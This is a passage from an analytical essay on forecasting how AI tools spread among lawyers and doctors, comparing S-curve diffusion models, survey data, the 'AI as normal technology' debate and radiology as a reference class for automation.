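| Predictable physical work | 72.5% | 73% |
| Unpredictable physical work | 45% | 46% |

The figure for physical work barely moved, while the figure for dealing with people nearly doubled. The error was in the model's first stage, not in the S-curve at the end of the calculation. The first stage is a judgement about when machines will be able to do something, and in 2017 it expected them to handle language later than they did. McKinsey's staged model has the same weakness here as a threshold model, with more stages at which it can go wrong.

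### One curve, several curves, or a bust

Since ChatGPT, several researchers have tried to make the S-curve fit AI. Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement*, needed a value of k to forecast the spread of AI agents, which carry out whole pieces of work instead of single tasks. They fitted one logistic curve to the nine yearly results of McKinsey's company survey from 2017 to 2025. The curve explained 70% of the variation, a poor fit for so few points, and they concluded that adoption "did not follow a clean S-curve" in those years. They then compared the result with other sources. The last column here applies the 4.4/k rule to each.

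| Source | k | Years from 10% to 90% of the ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Share of job advertisements on Indeed that mention AI | 0.13 | 34 |
| McKinsey's survey of companies | 0.25 | 18 |
| Value that Gupta and Kumar chose for the San Francisco area | 0.85 | 5 |
| Gartner's forecast for AI agents in business software | 2.1 | 2 |

The sources measure different things, so their results were bound to differ, and a logistic curve fitted the advertisement data even worse than the company data. Still, a range of two to 34 years is too wide to be much help. For comparison, the Texas bar's two surveys found that 30% of its lawyers used AI in 2024, the same share the ABA found nationally, and 62% in 2026. That rise implies a k of about 0.67 if the ceiling is 100%.

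Gupta and Kumar tested how much this matters. They scored 236 occupations on how much of the work AI agents could do and how many employers would have adopted them, then calculated what share would pass a "moderate risk" line in the San Francisco area by 2027. The share was 2.5% with a k of 0.40, 70.8% with 0.85 and 87.3% with 1.20. The order in which cities were affected stayed the same. So a forecaster could use such a model to rank places, but the dates it gives depend almost entirely on k, which nobody has measured well.

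A diffusion model can handle a stall followed by a jump by stacking S-curves. *The AI Transformation Gap Index (AITG)* (Barr, 2026) models a firm's use of AI as three successive logistic waves, each with its own steepness and timing, and contrasts this with the single adoption event in Bass's model. The idea suits the lawyers well, since a small wave of document tools levelled off at around 10% and a much larger wave of chatbots followed.

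A two-wave model has six adjustable numbers, because each wave has a ceiling, a steepness and a midpoint. The ABA's series from 2018 to 2024 has only seven points, one of which may be a repeat, so the model would fit almost any history. Before 2022 the second wave hadn't started, so there was no data from which to estimate it. Barr's own figures are illustrative, and Barr scored many of the inputs.

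A forecaster could have used Barr's ceiling on adoption, which rises as AI improves on standard tests. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of academic subjects, went from 43% in 2020 to 93% in 2024. Someone tracking those scores in 2021 would have been watching the right measure, but would have had no past case from which to estimate how many more lawyers would adopt AI for a given rise in scores.

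In Roman and Bertolotti's model (*Toward a new AI winter?*, 2026), the ceiling moves for a different reason. Each technology grows along a logistic curve, but progress in related technologies raises its ceiling, so a technology that has stalled can start growing again. That resembles what happened in law, where the push came from general-purpose language models and little of it came from the companies selling contract tools.

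The extended model adds supply, demand and investment. If investors respond only mildly to demand, the market overshoots a little and settles. If they respond strongly, or if technologies raise each other's ceilings quickly, the market goes through larger and larger booms and busts until demand collapses. In those conditions, two simulated markets whose starting demand differed by only 0.01 soon diverged. If real AI markets behaved like this, no forecaster could have dated the booms, because a survey of a few hundred lawyers can be off by two or three percentage points.

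There is little sign that they do, at least among users. The parameters are illustrative, and the closest match Roman and Bertolotti found was with trading in NFTs, the digital collectibles that boomed in 2021. Collectors can abandon NFTs quickly, and the lawyers' dip was tiny by comparison. IBM's Watson for Oncology looks more like a bust, but that was one product. Investment in AI companies could crash even if lawyers kept using their chatbots.

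A dip on its own is easier to model. Alpay and Alpay add a fading novelty effect to a growing usefulness effect:

use = N × e^(−αt) + U × (1 − e^(−βt))

N is the number of people who try the tool because it is new, α is how quickly they drop it, U is the number who will eventually find it useful, and β is how quickly they do. If novelty fades fast enough, total use falls before it rises. Stacked S-curves can't produce that dip, since a sum of rising curves always rises. The formula could reproduce the lawyers' figures from 2018 to 2021. It could not then produce a near-tripling between 2023 and 2024, because its usefulness term grows fastest at the start and then slows.

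### What a forecaster could have known in 2021

A forecaster at the end of 2021 had four years of ABA figures at 10% or below, and law firms' technology managers had reported similar numbers. Any curve fitted to those figures would have put the ceiling on adoption at around 10%, and an optimistic forecaster might have allowed for 15% or 20% by 2026.

That forecast was probably right for the tools then on sale, and it could have been made in 2017 without an adoption survey. Remus and Levy's billing data already showed that document review took up few hours at big firms. Forecasters could also have asked small firms what such a tool would cost to set up, and they would have learned that it wasn't worth the money for most lawyers. Most of those who missed the slow start had not asked who would gain from the tools.

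The threshold model could have predicted the jump only as a conditional. If a tool appeared that helped with most reading and writing and cost almost nothing to try, most lawyers would use it within a few years. Everything needed to make that forecast was available in 2021. The ceiling on adoption was easy to see, because nearly all lawyers read and write for a living and already had a computer. The speed was harder to predict, and the ordinary values of p and q would have put it at about half the actual speed.

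No diffusion model could have predicted whether a good general-purpose AI tool would arrive. There was some evidence that one might. OpenAI had given developers access to GPT-3, an earlier language model, in 2020, and it could already write a passable paragraph on request, though it also made things up and few lawyers had heard of it. Suppose a forecaster had put the chance of a good general-purpose tool by 2026 at one in four, with 60% of lawyers using AI if it came and 15% if it didn't. The weighted average is 26%, which is a reasonable single estimate but describes neither of the futures the forecaster had in mind. A law firm planning its training budget would have done better with the two figures and the odds.

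## Do today's forecasts of AI diffusion use the right lessons?

By early 2026, most US lawyers and doctors were using the kind of general-purpose tool that a forecaster in 2021 could only guess at. Forecasters still disagree about how soon AI will change the way people work. Some expect it to take decades, because organisations and laws change slowly. Others expect it to take years, because people have taken up chatbots quickly and more capable systems may remove some of the remaining obstacles themselves.

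### The case for decades

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University make the best-known case for slow diffusion in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. As Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* explains, they expect AI to transform the economy over decades. They think the effects would be gradual even if models kept improving fast, so the quality of a new model is not evidence for or against their view.

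They split the route from laboratory to society into four stages, in which researchers develop a capability, companies turn it into products, people learn to use the products, and organisations and laws adapt. Each stage has its own speed limit. Adaptation is the hardest to speed up because it often needs many people to agree on a change. Air traffic control, for example, still relies on technology from the middle of the 20th century, although the drawbacks of not modernising it are obvious.

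Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that AI has spread as fast as people think. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months, but a year later it had only about 200 million. A popular chart compares its early growth with the much slower growth of Facebook and Netflix. The comparison is uneven because social networks are of little use until a person's friends join, and Netflix began with few films and charged a subscription. Almost a year after the release of ChatGPT's more powerful "thinking" models, which work through a problem before answering, fewer than 1% of users used them on any given day.

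This position draws on two parts of the professions' record: the slow years before 2022 and the shallow use since. Evidence of shallow use is still accumulating. In a Thomson Reuters survey of 1,816 professionals in spring 2026, 74% used AI several times a week, but 91% said their organisation was getting less from it than it could (Legal Tech Monitor, 2026). Asked why their organisation's AI strategy had stalled, 47% said the tools weren't in place and 43% said people hadn't been trained to work in the new way. Thomson Reuters sells such tools, so it gains if firms feel behind, but Narayanan and Kapoor would predict these obstacles.

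Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that better technology won't overcome the barriers to diffusion fits the record less well. Two of the four obstacles to the early tools, narrow task coverage and costly set-up, shrank because the technology improved. They could fairly answer that only individual use has spread quickly, and that organisations have barely begun to adapt.

### The case for years

The blogger oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, objects to how Narayanan and Kapoor measure diffusion. About 40% of US adults had used generative AI, which put it ahead of the personal computer at the same age, yet the two stress that it assisted only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Both figures can be right, because the first measures adoption and the second combines adoption with depth of use. If 40% of workers used AI and it assisted 0.5% to 3.5% of all hours, it assisted the average user for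 0.5 to 3.5 hours of a 40-hour week.

The blogger also argues that a gradual start doesn't make a technology ordinary, since a slow transformation can still be unlike any before it. This is true, but it concerns the size of the change and doesn't help predict when it will happen.

Revenue is stronger evidence of adoption than a count of users, because customers have to pay. A reader who replied to Narayanan and Kapoor on AI as Normal Technology accepted much of their criticism of the chart but pointed out that the revenue of AI companies has grown faster than that of almost any companies before them. But revenue can overstate use, because a law firm can pay for a thousand licences that its lawyers seldom use.

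The most important argument for rapid diffusion is that capable AI could remove the obstacles to its own spread. In the scenario *AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others, AI systems speed up AI research and quickly become far more capable than people. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that the obstacles lie outside the AI, so improving its design wouldn't remove them. They concede that they are more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself.

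In the professions, capable AI agents should greatly shorten the work of setting up new tools but leave payment and liability rules roughly as they are. An agent could do much of the work of testing a bleed detector on a hospital's old scans, and it could connect a firm's document system to a new tool or write the staff training. But it can't change what Medicare pays for or accept liability for a missed diagnosis.

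This argument relies on the record since 2022, when a better product made some old obstacles irrelevant within three years. That record shows a rapid rise in the number of people using AI, but it contains no example yet of depth of use rising as quickly.

AI researchers expect a long gap between what AI can do and how widely it is used. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 survey in which their median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047. Their median date for the full automation of labour, which also requires employers to deploy the machines, was 2116. A year earlier the two dates were 2060 and 2164, so the gap shrank from 104 years to 69.

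The forecast dates for AI ability now look late. Forecasts from prediction markets and from models based on computing power have moved to the 2030s, and some leaders of AI companies expect human-level AI within four years. The dates for full automation are weak for the same reason as the World Economic Forum's forecast of audits by AI: the respondents know the technology better than they know the employers who would have to buy it. Sarma and colleagues advise planners to treat such forecasts as scenarios to prepare for, and to decide in advance which events would make them reconsider.

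### Choosing a reference class

A reference class is the set of past cases that a forecaster treats as similar to the new one. Four cases from earlier sections show that the choice of reference class can matter more than anything the forecaster does afterwards.

| Past case | What happened | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Electric motors in US manufacturing | From 4% of mechanical power in 1898 to nearly 90% in about 1940 | About 40 years |
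| Predictive coding in US lawsuits | Still not the normal method for most specialists ten years after a judge approved it | Unfinished |
| Mammogram software in US clinics | From about 5% of Medicare patients' screening mammograms in 2001 to 74% in 2008 | 7 years |
| Chatbots and other AI among US lawyers | From 11% in 2023 to about 60% in 2026 | 3 years |

In slides for a World Bank talk, Narayanan uses factory electrification as a model for the spread of AI. It is a good model for depth of use, since factory owners gained little from replacing a steam engine with an electric motor until they rearranged the factory around it. A law firm that gives everyone a chatbot but keeps its old way of staffing and billing cases is in much the same position. Electrification is a poor model for how many lawyers will try the next chatbot, because each of them can do so in an afternoon without rearranging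 anything.

Lawyers, who appear in both the second and last rows, mostly ignored one kind of AI for a decade and took up another in three years. Profession is therefore a poor basis for choosing a reference class, and treating all AI as one class is worse. It would be better to group past tools by how much they cost to try, who had to approve them, and whether they left the final decision to a person. By that standard, the next free or cheap drafting tool belongs with ChatGPT, and software that makes the final decision on a scan belongs with the AI eye test.

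### Does radiology generalise?

Radiology has become the favourite reference class for people who doubt that AI will take jobs. According to GRASP Lab's *This job has become the ultimate case study* (2026), technology executives mentioned radiology several times at Davos in January 2026, and it featured in a White House paper on AI and the economy.

West (2025), in *Radiology Automation Does Not Generalize to Other Jobs*, thinks this is a mistake, because law and insurance protect radiologists unusually well. He gives three reasons:

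- Patients can't legally use AI in place of a radiologist. West checked a random sample of ten AI radiology products and found none that a patient could legally use.
- Hospitals can't bill for an AI radiologist. Only one of the ten products had a billing code, and hospitals could use that code only in combination with human work.
- Malpractice insurance doesn't cover AI that reads scans alone.

He adds that the number of radiologists is a poor test, because training places limit the supply. If AI reduced demand for them, their pay would fall before their numbers did. Their pay hasn't fallen either, and the average rose by about a tenth after inflation between 2015 and 2025.

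The billing point is the strongest. Fortune (2026) reports that Medicare and its counterpart for people on low incomes, Medicaid, pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final read. A hospital that replaced its radiologists would lose those payments however good the software was. The insurance point is weaker because the exclusion people usually cite was written for other kinds of insurance.

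A commenter called titotal objected that patients were never going to buy scan readings themselves, and that the realistic threat is a hospital sending its scans to an AI company. West replied that the FDA's authorisations also restrict who may use the products inside a hospital, in one case to stroke specialists and people with similar training. Titotal also suggested that the law may forbid AI radiologists partly because they don't yet work well enough. If so, the slow automation of radiology is some evidence about the technology as well as the law.

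Others accept West's description of radiology but deny that it is unusual. Deena Mousa, in the Works in Progress article, writes that many of the more sophisticated knowledge jobs "look more like radiology", with varied tasks, high stakes and demand that grows as the service gets cheaper. She contrasts these jobs with content moderation, where machines make 94% of the decisions at Facebook and 98% at Instagram. No law requires a licensed moderator, and a wrong decision about a post is usually easy to reverse. One commenter on a copy of *Radiology Automation Does Not Generalize to Other Jobs* on the forum LessWrong suggests that surprisingly few jobs remain once we set aside manual work and the office work that law or custom reserves for people.

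The rules for lawyers and auditors support this reply. Only a licensed lawyer can represent someone else in a US court, and a company can't publish audited accounts without an auditor's signature. If legal protection makes radiology a special case, law and auditing are special cases too.

Narayanan, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, offers a different reason to generalise. As far as he can tell, nobody has identified a task at which radiologists still beat AI, yet the number of radiologists keeps growing. He suspects that jobs aren't simply bundles of tasks, and that other people's jobs look easier to divide up than our own because we don't see the details. His claim about radiologists' tasks is too strong, since most products still answer one question about one kind of scan. But his suspicion is a useful warning to anyone who uses a written description to judge whether an occupation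 can be automated, as Frey and Osborne did.

The eye test for diabetic damage partly tests West's argument, because it had none of the three protections and clinics still rarely used it. It is only one narrow product, but its low use suggests that removing the legal barriers in radiology wouldn't by itself lead hospitals to hand scan reading over to AI.

Both sides are arguing about whether AI will replace people, which is a separate question from whether people will use it. Radiologists were among the earliest doctors to use AI, and roughly a third used it before ChatGPT. Most lawyers now use chatbots, though they have kept their monopoly in court. Radiology is therefore a reasonable reference class for forecasting jobs in licensed professions over the next few years, but a misleading one for forecasting adoption.

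### Professionals' forecasts of their own use

Professionals know their own work, but they have also overestimated how quickly AI would become central to it, as technologists did with audits and radiologists. In a 2025 Thomson Reuters survey, 13% of respondents said generative AI was already central to their workflow, and another 29% expected it to be within a year. If they had all been right, the share would have reached 42% in 2026, but it was 16%.

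Professionals overestimated how much AI would change their work. Only about one in ten of the changes they expected happened, although the surveys questioned different people each year and respondents may have raised their standard for calling AI "central". Over the same year, the share of respondents whose organisation used generative AI nearly doubled. Lawyers in the 8am surveys underestimated adoption, which grew much faster than they had planned.

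They have since become a little more cautious. In 2026, 21% expected generative AI to become central within a year, down from 29%. They remain confident about the longer term, and 87% expect it to be central within five years, including those who say it already is.

Thomson Reuters asked the same questions about AI agents. Of the respondents, 15% worked at organisations that used agents, and another 53% at organisations that were planning or considering using them. Only 7% said agents were central to their own workflow, but 20% expected them to be within a year and 77% by 2030.

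If the one-year forecast for agents is no more accurate than the one for generative AI, the 7% will be about 9% a year later. The 77% is harder to correct, because nobody has yet been able to check a five-year forecast of this kind. When a one-year forecast is missed, the change might still come in year three, or it might never come.

Adoption by organisations is safer to forecast. Generative AI rose from 12% in 2024 to 40% two years later. Agents are now at 15%, and the same growth would take them to about 46% in 2028. However, generative AI spread by helping people with drafts, whereas agents act for them. In a 2024 Thomson Reuters survey, more than 95% of professionals were ethically comfortable letting AI do basic administrative tasks, but fewer than 10% were comfortable letting it represent clients in court or make final decisions on complex matters. Agents that file documents and chase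 invoices could well reach 46%, but agents that advise clients probably won't.

### How many doctors will use AI for diagnosis in 2028?

A forecast of AI use in diagnosis depends heavily on the choice of reference class. In American Medical Association surveys, about as many US doctors used AI to help with diagnosis in 2024 as to summarise medical research, but by 2026 more than twice as many used it for summaries. A forecaster can ask whether diagnosis will continue its own trend or follow that of summaries.

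The paths are easiest to compare by their odds, the number of users divided by the number of non-users. If the odds grow by a constant factor each year, adoption follows the standard S-curve with a ceiling of 100%. For diagnosis in 2026 the odds were 0.17 / 0.83, or 0.205.

| Path for diagnosis | Change from 2024 to 2026 | Growth in odds | Odds after the same growth again | Forecast for 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
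| Its own | 12% to 17% | 1.5 times | 0.308 | 24% |
| That of research summaries | 13% to 39% | 4.3 times | 0.876 | 47% |

These figures assume that the surveys were two years apart, but doctors answered in autumn 2024 and early 2026, about 15 months apart, so the same growth again only takes us to spring 2027. Continuing that growth to early 2028 gives 28% and 68%. *2 in 3 physicians are using health AI* (Henry, 2025) also gives results for summer 2023, when 11% of doctors used AI for diagnosis and 6% used it for research summaries. Measuring growth from then lowers the forecasts to 24% and 56%. The slow path therefore reaches about a quarter of doctors, and the fast path about half or more.

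Doctors' plans point to the fast path. Among those who thought AI help with diagnosis was relevant to their practice, 45% already used it or expected to by the end of 2026. If three quarters of all doctors thought it relevant and they followed their plans, about 34% of all doctors would be using it by then, twice the current share. But the generative AI forecasts above are a reason to discount one-year plans heavily.

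AI has meanwhile become very good at diagnosis. On 22 October 2026 Microsoft researchers published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a system in which several AI "doctors" propose and debate diagnoses. They tested it on 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. For each case, it began with a short patient description and had to ask questions and order tests. Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026) reports that it was more than twice as accurate as general physicians. According to Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), it was right in 83% of cases, against 36% for physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases it scored 80% against 47%.

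The Korean journalist Park Jeong-min's *Better than a Doctor* (2026) reports TechCrunch's objection that the physicians were generalists, whereas hospitals normally send cases this hard to specialists or teams. The cases were also simulations. However, an AI model also beat two experienced physicians in an earlier study that used real emergency department records from Beth Israel, a Boston hospital, according to Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026). Accuracy probably won't be what keeps doctors from using such systems in 2028. The four explanations for the early tools' slow spread matter more, and they don't all lead to the same forecast.

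Task coverage favours the fast path. A bleed detector is useful only to people who deal with head scans, but nearly every doctor who sees patients has to diagnose them, so AI that helps with diagnosis has many more potential users.

Payment incentives favour slow adoption, at least for a system like Microsoft's. Park reports that it at least halved the estimated cost of reaching a diagnosis, partly by avoiding unnecessary tests. Insurers and patients would gain from that, but a hospital that earns a fee for each test would lose income. A doctor who asks a cheap chatbot for a second opinion doesn't lose income this way.

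Liability is also a reason to expect slow adoption. It matters most in hard cases, where a doctor takes a legal risk by following unusual advice. An AI adds little by confirming an obvious diagnosis, so its most helpful advice also carries the most legal risk.

Some AI products take more work to set up than others. A doctor can describe a case to a chatbot in a minute, but a system that reads the patient's record needs the hospital to install it and may need FDA clearance.

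The slow path seems more likely, by perhaps three to one. Doctors who summarise research with a chatbot could ask the same chatbot about a diagnosis, but few say they do. Better accuracy alone may not change that, since chatbots improved a great deal between the two surveys and the share reporting this use rose by only five percentage points.

A strong result from the clinical study of real patients that Microsoft has begun with Beth Israel would be a good reason to switch to the fast path. So would a medical society making an AI second opinion part of standard care. Liability would then favor using AI instead of discouraging it, because a doctor who skipped the AI and missed the diagnosis would have departed from normal practice.
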